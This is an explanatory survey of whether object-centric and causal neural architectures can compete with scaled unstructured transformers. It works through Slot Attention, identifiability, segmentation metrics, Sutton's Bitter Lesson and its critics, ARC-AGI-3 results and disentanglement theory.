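# Can object-centric and causal architectures stay competitive with scaled unstructured models?

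## What structured and unstructured models are

Object-centric and causal architectures are neural networks whose internal representations are divided into parts with intended meanings. In an object-centric model, each part should stand for one object in a scene. In a causal model, each part should stand for a quantity, such as an object's position, that someone could change with effects elsewhere. Both are structured models because the architecture or the training objective forces the representation into parts that the designers chose in advance. An unstructured model has no such division. It is usually a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in which every input vector can exchange information with every other.

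Researchers who favour structure expect it to make networks easier to interpret and let them learn from less data. Others expect general networks, given more data and computing power, to outperform any structured design. Nearly all the experiments use images, video, or simulated and robotic control, so applying their results to language models is an extrapolation.

An unstructured vision model typically processes an image in the way that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed for the vision transformer. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, and turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map. It adds a learned vector for the patch's position, and the transformer's layers then mix information among all the patches. With patches of 14 pixels, a 224 × 224 photograph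 of a red ball, a blue cube and a lamp on a table becomes a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors, called dense features. The ball might cover twenty of them, but nothing in the format marks those twenty as belonging together, and because the layers mix information freely, information about the ball can also end up in the vectors for patches of the table.

An object-centric model represents the same photograph as a handful of vectors, called slots. Ideally, one slot holds the ball, another the cube, another the lamp, and another the table and wall. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on identical images. The dense features of DINOv2, a widely used pretrained encoder, were 256 vectors of 384 numbers, or 98,304 numbers per image. The object-centric version had 7 slots of 256 numbers, since the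 scenes held at most six objects plus a background. That made 1,792 numbers per image, about 55 times fewer.

### Slot Attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the module that most current object-centric models use to produce their slots. The module takes a grid of $N$ feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and returns $K$ slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$. In the original work, a small convolutional network produced the grid, but the vectors of a vision transformer work equally well. Below, "patch" refers to a vector from either source.

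The slots start as random draws from a bell curve whose mean and spread the model learns. All slots share that curve and all later parameters, so no slot is reserved for balls or for the left side of the picture. The slots need to start with different values because identical slots would receive identical updates and stay identical.

Next the module scores every patch against every slot. Learned linear maps $k$ and $q$ bring the two into a common space of dimension $D$, and the score is a scaled dot product:

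$$M_{i,j} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

A softmax then turns the scores into shares. It runs across the slots, separately for each patch:

$$\text{attn}_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{i,l}}}$$

Each patch's attention weights therefore sum to one across the slots, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. Locatello and colleagues describe this as competition between slots. In ordinary transformer attention, the softmax would run across the patches instead, and nothing would prevent two slots from attending to the same object.

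Each slot then collects a weighted mean of the patches, using a third learned map $v$:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{i,j}\, v(x_i), \qquad W_{i,j} = \frac{\text{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \text{attn}_{l,j}}$$

Dividing by the slot's total attention keeps a slot with many patches from growing larger than a slot with few. A gated recurrent unit, a small learned network that blends an old state with new input, then combines the previous slot with $u_j$. Another small network may refine the result. This cycle repeats, and the original experiments ran it three times.

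A toy example shows how slots group patches. Each patch has a single feature, colour, which is positive for red and negative for blue. Patches 1 and 2 lie on the red ball and have values 2 and 1, while patch 3 lies on the blue cube and has value −2. Slot A happens to start at 0.5 and slot B at 0.1, so both start slightly red. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that $k$, $q$ and $v$ leave their inputs unchanged and that the weighted mean replaces the old slot.

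Patch 1 scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 with slot A and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 with slot B, so A's share of it is $e^{1.0}/(e^{1.0}+e^{0.2})$, or 0.69. The same sum gives A 0.60 of patch 2 and 0.31 of patch 3. Slot A's new value is (0.69 × 2 + 0.60 × 1 − 0.31 × 2) / 1.60 = 0.85. Slot B, which took the larger part of the blue patch, moves to −0.26. Two more rounds finish the job:

| Round | A's share of patches 1, 2, 3 | Slot A | Slot B |
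|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69, 0.60, 0.31 | 0.85 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.75, 0.10 | 1.35 | −1.09 |
| 3 | 0.99, 0.92, 0.01 | 1.51 | −1.75 |

Slot A ends close to the average of the two red patches, and slot B ends close to the blue patch. If the softmax had run across patches, the first round would have moved both slots towards the ball, to 1.34 and 0.61.

The model trains the learned maps by decoding the slots back into an image. The decoder handles each slot separately. It copies the slot onto a blank grid, adds position information, and produces a colour image and a score for how strongly each pixel belongs to that slot. A softmax across slots turns these scores into masks, and the sum of the masked images is the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original, and uses no labels. Researchers inspect the masks,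 a by-product of this process, to see which pixels each slot covers.

Locatello and colleagues tested their model on CLEVR6, a collection of synthetic pictures with up to six plain geometric solids. Its masks scored 98.8 for agreement with the true objects, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they replaced Slot Attention with an ordinary network that mapped the same features to an ordered list of slots, the score fell to 60.4.

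Still, the equations contain no definition of an object. The procedure is close to soft k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters, and it groups whatever makes reconstruction easy. On Tetrominoes, a dataset of simple coloured blocks, one of five training runs cut the images into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the reported average. They also expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, and *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) found it. The paper tested a strengthened version of Slot Attention on the MOVi datasets, which show realistic scanned objects against detailed backgrounds, and it did about as well as dividing the image into regular blocks. The paper's remedy was to have the slots reconstruct a pretrained encoder's features instead of pixels. So "structured" describes the format that a designer imposes,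 and whether a slot holds one object has to be checked on each dataset.

"Unstructured" is also a matter of degree. Every network has inductive biases, which are assumptions in its design that steer it towards some solutions over others. A convolutional network has strong biases for images. It assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the vision transformer has much less of this bias, but still some. Cutting the image into patches assumes that pixels within a patch are related, and part of every layer treats each patch the same way regardless of position. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) fed a transformer individual pixels instead of patches and got better results than baselines that kept the assumption about neighbours. Pixel transformers, patch transformers, convolutional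 networks and slot models form a rough scale from least to most built-in structure. Many slot models also contain a vision transformer, so the comparison is often between a general network and the same network with an added grouping step.

### Causal variables and identifiability

A causal variable is a quantity in the process behind the data that an intervention can change and that affects other quantities. The lamp in the photograph has at least two, its position $p$ and its brightness $b$. Somebody could slide the lamp along the table or turn a dimmer, and a brighter lamp makes the tabletop brighter. The camera turns these values into pixels, $x = g(p, b)$. The goal of causal representation learning is to recover $p$ and $b$ from the pixels alone.

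The variables are identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, determine them up to harmless changes. An encoder that outputs $3b + 1$ and $-2p$ has recovered the variables, because each output still tracks one real quantity, though in a different order and different units. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) uses this standard, recovery up to reordering, scaling and a constant offset.

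Now suppose the encoder outputs $p + b$ and $p - b$. A decoder can still redraw the photograph perfectly, because half the sum of the outputs gives the lamp's position and half their difference gives its brightness. But raising the first output by one unit while holding the second fixed both moves the lamp by half a unit and brightens it by half a unit. The reconstruction error is zero, yet neither output on its own lets someone read off or adjust a single cause. Mansouri and colleagues note that without extra assumptions, infinitely many sets of hidden variables fit the same images.

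Ruling out the mixtures requires something more, such as pairs of images taken before and after a change to a single variable. If training requires each such change to shift only one output, the mixed encoder no longer qualifies, because turning up the dimmer raises $p + b$ and lowers $p - b$. Two different settings of the variables must also never give the same picture, a condition on the camera that the literature calls injectivity. A lamp hidden behind the cube violates this condition because the picture is then consistent with several lamp positions.

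Slots do not solve this problem. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* that under certain conditions a network must recover the true objects, but only up to the order of the slots and an arbitrary invertible function inside each one. The pair $p + b$, $p - b$ is an invertible function of $p$ and $b$, so a slot that stores the lamp in this scrambled form still counts as recovering it under their definition. To address the same gap, Mansouri and colleagues used slots to separate the objects, then needed image pairs of the kind described above to separate each object's properties.

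Relations between objects are a separate difficulty. The proof by Brady and colleagues allows any statistical or causal dependence between objects, which makes it widely applicable but also means it doesn't guarantee that a model will recover those dependencies. For example, having separate slots for the lamp and the table doesn't tell us that the lamp lights the table. Brady and colleagues also assume that each pixel depends on at most one object, but a pixel of lit tabletop depends on both the lamp and the table. Shadows and reflections also break this assumption, though a model may still work tolerably when they are faint.

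Experiments have not settled what the theory leaves open. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistent lack of empirical evidence that object-centric methods help identify causal mechanisms.

### Two scores for object masks

Papers on object-centric models usually report how well the slots' masks match the true outlines of the objects, and two scores dominate.

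FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, measures grouping. Consider every pair of pixels that lie on objects, leaving the background aside. The model agrees with the truth on a pair if both put the two pixels together or both keep them apart. The Rand index $RI$ is the share of pairs on which they agree, and the adjustment subtracts the agreement $E[RI]$ that random grouping would produce:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{RI - E[RI]}{1 - E[RI]}$$

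A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0. Papers often multiply by 100.

The other score, mBO or mean best overlap, measures how well masks fit. For each true object $G_k$ it finds the predicted mask $P_j$ with the highest intersection over union (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together), and then averages over the $K$ objects:

$$\text{mBO} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_j \text{IoU}(G_k, P_j)$$

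FG-ARI and mBO can rate the same masks very differently. Suppose the ball covers 100 pixels and its slot's mask covers all of them plus 100 pixels of wall. FG-ARI ignores the wall, so the spill doesn't lower the score. For mBO, the overlap is 100 out of 200, so the ball contributes only 0.5. Slot models' masks tend to spill over in this way. On MOVi-E, where scenes hold 11 to 23 objects, Rubinstein and colleagues report 71.1 in FG-ARI but only 24.2 in mBO for DINOSAUR, the model that reconstructs pretrained features.

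Researchers have come to trust FG-ARI less. *When Slots Compete* (2026) omits it because, it argues, the metric favours under-segmentation, where one mask covers several objects. The paper omits it even though its own method doubled the FG-ARI score on MOVi-E, from 32.24 to 64.11. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) cites evidence that the metric can be biased towards either lumping objects together or splitting them. Including the background doesn't solve the problem, because the background is large and easy to segment. In a constructed example from *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026), a prediction that splits the foreground object into fragments scores 0.939 on ARI with the background included, but only 0.455 on FG-ARI and 0.381 on mBO. mBO also has a flaw, since two objects can count the same mask as their best match.

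For video, researchers can compute either score frame by frame or over the whole clip. The whole-clip version also penalises a slot that follows the ball for ten frames and then jumps to the cube. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) reports an FG-ARI of 45.1 on single frames of YouTube-VIS, a set of real-world videos, and 38.0 for the same model over whole clips.

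### What "competitive" can mean

A claim that structured models are competitive means little until it is clear what the comparison holds equal.

A comparison may hold the data equal by training both models on the same images and then measuring which is more accurate. If structure supplies knowledge that a general network would otherwise have to learn, the structured model's advantage should be largest when there are few training images. Kapl and colleagues vary the number of training images and their diversity separately, because a model learns less from forty thousand pictures of the same few objects than from forty thousand pictures of many. When a model uses a pretrained encoder, "equal data" covers only the images used after pretraining, since the encoder has already seen a very large image collection.

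A comparison may instead hold training compute equal. Models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of compute, even when both are structured. Slot Attention and its predecessor IODINE both scored 98.8 on CLEVR6, but on eight graphics processors Slot Attention trained in about 24 hours and IODINE in about seven days. The slower model is worse for a developer with a fixed budget, because the same money would pay to train a larger version of the faster one.

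Slots can still reduce the computation needed to run a trained model. A transformer that answers questions about an image compares every input vector with every input vector, including itself. Seven slots therefore require 49 comparisons, while 256 dense features require 65,536, not counting the words of the question. The reduction applies only to this later stage. The encoder must still process the full grid before its features can be grouped into slots, so a system that processes each image once will gain much less than one that reuses the same slots many times.

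Distribution shift means that the data in use differ from the data in training. One kind is compositional generalization, where a model trained on red cubes and blue spheres has to handle a blue cube. To test this, Kapl and colleagues reserved 20% of the possible combinations of properties. On the easiest training set of CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with rich surface textures, slots beat dense features by 7.0 percentage points when a two-layer transformer answered the questions, but lost by 2.9 points when the transformer had five layers. The images, encoder and test were the same, so which representation did better depended on how much computation came after the encoder.

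Breadth of tasks is the hardest sense of "competitive" to satisfy and the one with the least evidence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the vision transformer on ImageNet, several smaller classification sets and a suite of 19 further tasks that includes medical and satellite images. Locatello and colleagues tested Slot Attention on finding objects and predicting their properties in synthetic scenes. Rubinstein and colleagues complain that most later work has stayed with object discovery, scored by FG-ARI or mBO, and has seldom tested whether the slots are useful for other tasks. A model that handles only separable objects on a conveyor belt could be enough for a maker of sorting robots, but not for a company selling one general model for documents, photographs and code.

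## The case that scale will win

The best-known argument that general models will come out ahead is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge, by a large margin. The argument rests on four premises:

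1. Computation becomes exponentially cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
2. Search and learning can keep turning extra computation into better performance, seemingly without limit.
3. Building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term, but the gains later level off and can even hold back progress.
4. In practice, researchers who build knowledge in tend to neglect the methods that scale. Their time is limited, they become attached to their approach, and their additions make the system less able to use more computation.

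Sutton expects structured models to win some comparisons. If computing power stayed constant, he writes, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. A slot model that beats a transformer on a small training set is consistent with his view, since he predicts that such leads disappear as compute grows. Testing that prediction requires repeating the comparison at several levels of compute.

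Sutton argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", because the world's complexity is endless. He says they should build in only methods that let a system find such things for itself. Slots build in the assumption that a scene consists of objects, and causal graphs build in assumptions about what affects what, so both go against his advice.

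### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton attributes the win to massive, deep search on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force wasn't a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way. The same pattern repeated in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to reduce the need for search, but this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs searched at scale and learned by playing against themselves.

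In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models of sequences that required much more computation, and the statistical approach won. Deep learning later relied even less on built-in knowledge and used even more computation.

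Vision is the case closest to slots. Early systems looked for edges, simple solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small image regions). Deep networks replaced all of these and, Sutton writes, kept only convolution and certain invariances. The vision transformer soon dropped most of convolution's assumptions too. Nottingham recounts in *the bitter lesson six years on* that the transformer reached the state of the art after training on more than 300 million images.

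Vincent Sitzmann, a computer-vision researcher at MIT, expects this to continue. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes his view that world models skip the usual intermediate representations, while researchers keep tuning separate systems for tasks such as segmentation and 3D reconstruction. Slots are one such representation. Brown IVL's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) disputes his premise that acting in the world is the sole purpose of computer vision. The premise matters because a robot might manage without an explicit list of objects, but a doctor measuring a tumour needs its outline.

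Sutton chose his four cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often built-in knowledge loses. The physicist Michael Nielsen points to integer factorization, the task of splitting a whole number into smaller factors, where algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than faster chips.

Nielsen also disputes the account of chess. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, combined search with built-in knowledge. It examined roughly 200 million positions per second and evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which drew on deep knowledge of the game. For example, when a rook was blocked by a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have had on an open file. Its designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. Other features came from expert analysis of games that Deep Blue's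 predecessors had lost.

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, without hand-designed features, arrived some twenty years after Deep Blue. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. This vagueness is a serious problem for anyone choosing an architecture, because a structured model that leads for ten years may be well worth building even if a general one later overtakes it.

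### How slots and causal graphs could hold a model back

Applying the pattern the essay describes to slots and causal graphs requires explaining what would go wrong with them. The most direct explanation is that their assumptions are sometimes false.

Unlike a grid of dense features, Slot Attention requires someone to choose the number of slots. Kapl and colleagues could use seven because they knew how many objects their scenes held. In a scene with twelve objects, one slot for the background leaves six for the rest, an average of two objects per slot, and more training images can't change that. A user can run Slot Attention with more slots, but spare slots may split one object into pieces.

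Other scenes, such as smoke, a river or a heap of laundry, don't divide into a fixed set of objects, and the useful division depends on the task. A robot folding laundry needs to find the shirts, while one sewing on buttons needs to find the buttons. Training a slot model to reconstruct images gives it no information about which division the task needs.

With causal graphs, the danger lies in the arrows that the designer leaves out. Suppose the brightness of a tabletop is $t = 2b + 3w$, where $b$ is the brightness of a lamp and $w$ is the daylight from a window. People turn the lamp up as the daylight fades, so $b$ stays close to $1 - w$. If the designer's graph omits the window, the model has to explain $t$ using $b$ alone. Replacing $w$ with $1 - b$ gives

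$$t \approx 2b + 3(1 - b) = 3 - b$$

The model learns that turning up the lamp by one unit darkens the table by one unit, when it actually brightens the table by two. More recordings of the same room only make the wrong estimate more precise. A network that can also use the window may be able to separate the lamp's effect from the window's, because people sometimes forget to adjust the lamp.

Hardware could also work against structured designs. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that makers of specialised AI chips have to commit to a particular network structure. He meant this as a criticism of Sutton, since each new problem might then need new chips. But it also implies that an unusual architecture starts at a disadvantage on chips made for the dominant one. The disadvantage is probably small for Slot Attention, because it mostly computes the same dot products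 and weighted sums as a transformer, although its rounds have to run one after another. Methods that search through many possible causal graphs have less in common with a transformer and may fare worse.

Another argument for scale is that research on general methods accumulates more widely than research on specialized ones. Sutton calls the attempts to build human knowledge into speech recognition "a colossal waste". Similarly, a technique that stops slots from jumping between objects helps only slot models, whereas better training methods for transformers help everyone who uses transformers. Object-centric research has already relied on this wider progress. When Slot Attention failed on realistic images, researchers fixed it by having it reconstruct the features of a pretrained encoder. This gives Sutton some support, because the improvement came from a general network trained at scale.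 It also shows that researchers can add structure on top of such a network and benefit from its progress.

### Human design inside general models

General networks contain human design too. Brooks's first example is convolution, which builds in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in an image. He expected that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this for itself. The later success of the vision transformer weakens this point, though that success depended on a very large collection of images.

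Brooks argues more broadly that when people stop building knowledge into a model, they move their effort to designing the network and training procedure and to collecting and labelling the data. He cites a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. He argues that people don't make that mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. Training on many more labelled signs might fix the problem, but Brooks considers that another way of building in knowledge. He wants comparisons to count all the resources used, including human work and energy.

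Attention is also a human design, and Sutton does not object to clever design in itself. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. By that standard, Slot Attention is hard to rule out in advance. But the competition between its slots assumes that a scene divides into a few separate things, and Sutton's essay warns against such assumptions about the world. Experiments would have to show whether this one limits performance at scale.

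The case for built-in structure is strongest where data are scarce and the structure is known exactly. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid, are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable when the network enforces the right symmetries. Learning without enforcing them seems to take much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. Max Welling has worked on gauge-equivariant convolutional networks, which build in symmetries of this sort, and has discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute on the machine-learning podcast TWIML.

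Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, thinks the bitter lesson applies more to fields where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Physical symmetries and some causal laws have exact definitions, but "object" has no comparable one. By Rezende's criterion, Sutton's argument applies more to slots for everyday scenes than to symmetries in physics.

### General models on ARC-AGI-3

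The strongest recent evidence for Sutton's side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The games assume only "core knowledge priors", the basic notions people bring to any new scene, such as the idea that the world contains objects. If built-in object representations were essential anywhere, they would probably be essential in these games.

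When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched in March 2026, the best score by a leading general model was 0.50%, according to the paper on it by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats this harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep.

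Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. On the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but on the second it never fell below 96%. Performance therefore depends heavily on how a system stores what it has learned during a game. The second harness preserves a hidden reasoning state that ARC Prize cannot inspect.

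Astra's written notes on the Standard harness are easier to examine. They list objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand that the model made up as it played. One note gives the player's position, the direction it is facing and what it is carrying. In a separate setup that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A general model can thus produce an explicit, object-based description of a scene when a task requires one. The notes don't show whether its internal vectors also represent objects separately.

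Researchers often expect structure to help a model learn from less experience. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's context tools, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. But the comparison counts only experience within the games, not the vast amount of data Astra was trained on beforehand.

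These results show that a general model can become very good at these games, which makes it hard to argue that the games require built-in objects. ARC Prize's account of the results mentions no object-based system, so it doesn't directly compare slots with a general model. A structured model might do as well with less training or at lower cost. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000, not counting training. ARC Prize also points out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

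### Sutton on language models

Sutton doubts that language models are a clean example of his lesson, though many people cite his essay as a reason to scale them up. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of an approach based on human knowledge that did well for a time and then lost. In the 2026 podcast with Sequoia Capital, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

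Rogers (2026) explains in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that a chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to write the text that language models learn from. She argues that scaling has therefore made language models more dependent on human knowledge, while giving researchers less control over that knowledge.

Human writing is full of nouns, descriptions of things and explanations of what causes what. A model trained on it can learn a human way of dividing the world into objects, even if that division isn't built into its architecture. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores are therefore better evidence that a network doesn't need slots than that computation alone will discover objects.

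Sutton and the advocates of structured models agree that good abstractions matter, but differ over whether a designer should choose them. Sutton recently told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, makes a network generalize well. When networks do generalize well, he said, it is because researchers tried different representations and settled on one that worked. He wants automated methods to do this instead. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that an agent has to learn its own abstractions because the right ones depend on the world it is in.

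Sutton also told Patel that the bitter lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years. It might stop holding if computing power grows faster than the supply of useful data. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data...* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will have used all public human text by some point between 2026 and 2032. Sutton rejects synthetic data, meaning examples that programs generate, as a solution, but The Next Web notes that the evidence is mixed. Models degrade when synthetic data replace human data, but one group of researchers found no such collapse when synthetic data were added to human data. If there is a shortage, designs that learn more from each example will become more valuable, and cheaper computation alone will not make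 up for the missing data.

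## The case for building objects and causes in

Advocates of structured models expect them to learn more from each example because they believe a scene or physical system consists of parts that work independently, so one part can change while the others stay the same. A model with matching parts could learn each part once, reuse it in new settings and relearn only the part that changed.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) is the standard statement of this view. It defines a mechanism as the rule that sets one variable from its direct causes. Its principle of independent causal mechanisms is that changing one of these rules doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The paper draws from this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that when the data change, usually only a few mechanisms have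 changed. A model with modules that match the mechanisms would then have to adapt only a few of them in a new environment, and should need fewer examples.

In the earlier example of the lit tabletop, brightness is $t = 2b + 3w$, where $b$ is the lamp's light and $w$ is the daylight, and people keep $b$ close to $1 - w$. A causal model stores the rule for light and the rule for people's habits separately. A purely statistical model that estimates daylight from the tabletop alone learns $w = t - 2$, which is accurate as long as the habit lasts. If the household then fixes the lamp at 0.5, $t$ is 1 on a dark night, and the statistical model estimates the daylight at −1. The causal model replaces its rule for habits, keeps its rule for light, and solves $1 = 2(0.5) + 3w$ to get the correct answer, 0.

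This works only if the modeller knows which rule stayed the same. If the household had bought a brighter bulb instead, the rule for light would have changed. *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) points out that data from the old environments can't determine which mechanisms will stay the same in a new one.

Schölkopf and colleagues also differ from Sutton on why large general networks have succeeded. They credit massive data, high-capacity models and fast computers, but add that the successful networks were tested on data from the same distribution as their training data. They cite an argument that pretraining and data augmentation may not be enough when the two distributions differ. A defender of scale can reply that few situations fall outside a sufficiently varied training set.

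Researchers had already begun to build the idea into networks. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes experiments in which networks trained in competition with one another learned independent mechanisms that transferred between quite different domains. It also describes how Goyal and colleagues put a set of modules inside a recurrent network and used attention to coordinate them.

### Counting scenes and counting objects

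A model that represents objects separately should need less training data, because there are far fewer types of object than ways to combine them. Suppose a scene has five positions, and each holds one of 100 types of object. There are $100^5$, or 10 billion, possible scenes, so a million training images can cover at most 0.01% of them. But a model that recognises an object in the same way wherever it appears has only 100 types to learn. Twenty images could in principle show every type once, and a million images would contain an average of 50,000 examples of each.

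The saving is real only if an object looks much the same whatever is next to it. If its appearance depends on one neighbour, perhaps because of a shadow, the model has 10,000 ordered pairs to learn. If it depends on everything else in the scene, the count returns to 10 billion.

The training images also have to include every type, where a type covers everything a slot must store about an object. If the 100 types are ten shapes in ten colours, the model has to see all 100 combinations. Learning shapes and colours separately would reduce the number of combinations it has to see, but this requires structure inside the slot, which an object-centric model doesn't automatically have.

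For an object-centric architecture to help, the task also has to divide by object. In a scene with five objects, a model can answer "is there a red ball?" by checking each object separately, but to answer "which two objects will collide?" it has to compare ten pairs.

Even when all this holds, the 10 billion figure applies only to a learner that treats every scene as unrelated to every other, like a lookup table. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so it can reuse some of what it learns about an object in one place when the object appears in another. The count therefore shows how large the saving could be over a very poor learner, but the saving over a transformer has to be measured by experiment.

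### Why images alone don't determine the variables

The count also assumes that the model can find the parts. Even with perfect reconstruction, an encoder can mix the lamp's position $p$ with its brightness $b$. If position and brightness vary independently in the world, one remedy could be to train the encoder so that its outputs vary independently too. Much of the work on disentanglement, which tries to give each underlying factor of the data its own output, relied on some version of this idea.

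Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the remedy fails unless further assumptions hold. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with bell curves. Measure $p$ and $b$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that they follow independent normal distributions. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

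$$u = \frac{p + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b - p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of $b$ minus half the variance of $p$, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So $u$ and $v$ have the same joint distribution as $p$ and $b$. A camera that turns $p$ and $b$ into photographs can equally be described as one that takes $u$ and $v$, rotates them back to $p$ and $b$, and then produces the photograph. Both descriptions give the same photographs with the same frequencies. An encoder that separates one pair of variables must mix the other, and nothing in the photographs favours either pair.

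Rotating a circular bell curve leaves it unchanged. Locatello and colleagues extend this trick to any set of independent variables with a density. They stretch each variable until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. For example, if $p$ and $b$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pair (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0.76, 0.76). Raising $p$ alone to 0.84 changes the result to (0.92, 0.50), so a change in one real quantity changes both outputs. Their theorem states that for two or more variables, infinitely many such maps preserve the distribution while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere.

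*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the problem remains even with infinite data. More photographs of the same kind only give a more exact estimate of the distribution, which is the same under all the rival descriptions. Choosing between them requires an inductive bias that suits the data or some form of supervision.

Real data may have structure that a model can exploit, so the theorem didn't show that the methods of the time would fail in practice. To test them, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. They also couldn't find a way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings chosen using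 one dataset and one score did at least as well as a random choice 54.9% of the time when tried on another dataset with another score.

The theorem supports the advocates' view that assumptions are necessary, but it gives no reason to prefer theirs. Labels can also supply the missing information, as can training data in which the factors vary in ways that help identify them.

### What restores identifiability

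*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of extra information that theorists have used to recover hidden variables, including an observed label such as the environment, the order of events in time, several views of the same scene, and interventions.

Environments help because they break the rotational symmetry of the bell curve. Suppose the photographs come from two rooms. In the first, $p$ and $b$ both have variance 1, as before. In the second, people move the lamp around more, and the variance of $p$ is 4. The covariance of the rotated variables $u$ and $v$ in that room is $(1 - 4)/2 = -1.5$, so they are no longer independent. A method that requires independent outputs in each room will therefore reject $u$ and $v$. If the camera mixes the variables linearly, the method can recover $p$ and $b$ up to their order, scale and sign.

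The two variances have to change by different factors between rooms. If both quadrupled in the second room, the covariance would stay at zero and the data could not rule out the rotation. The method also assumes that the variables are independent within each room, but causal variables may not be. If people turn up the lamp at dusk, for example, its brightness depends on daylight. When the amount of variation changes over time, segments of a video can replace the rooms.

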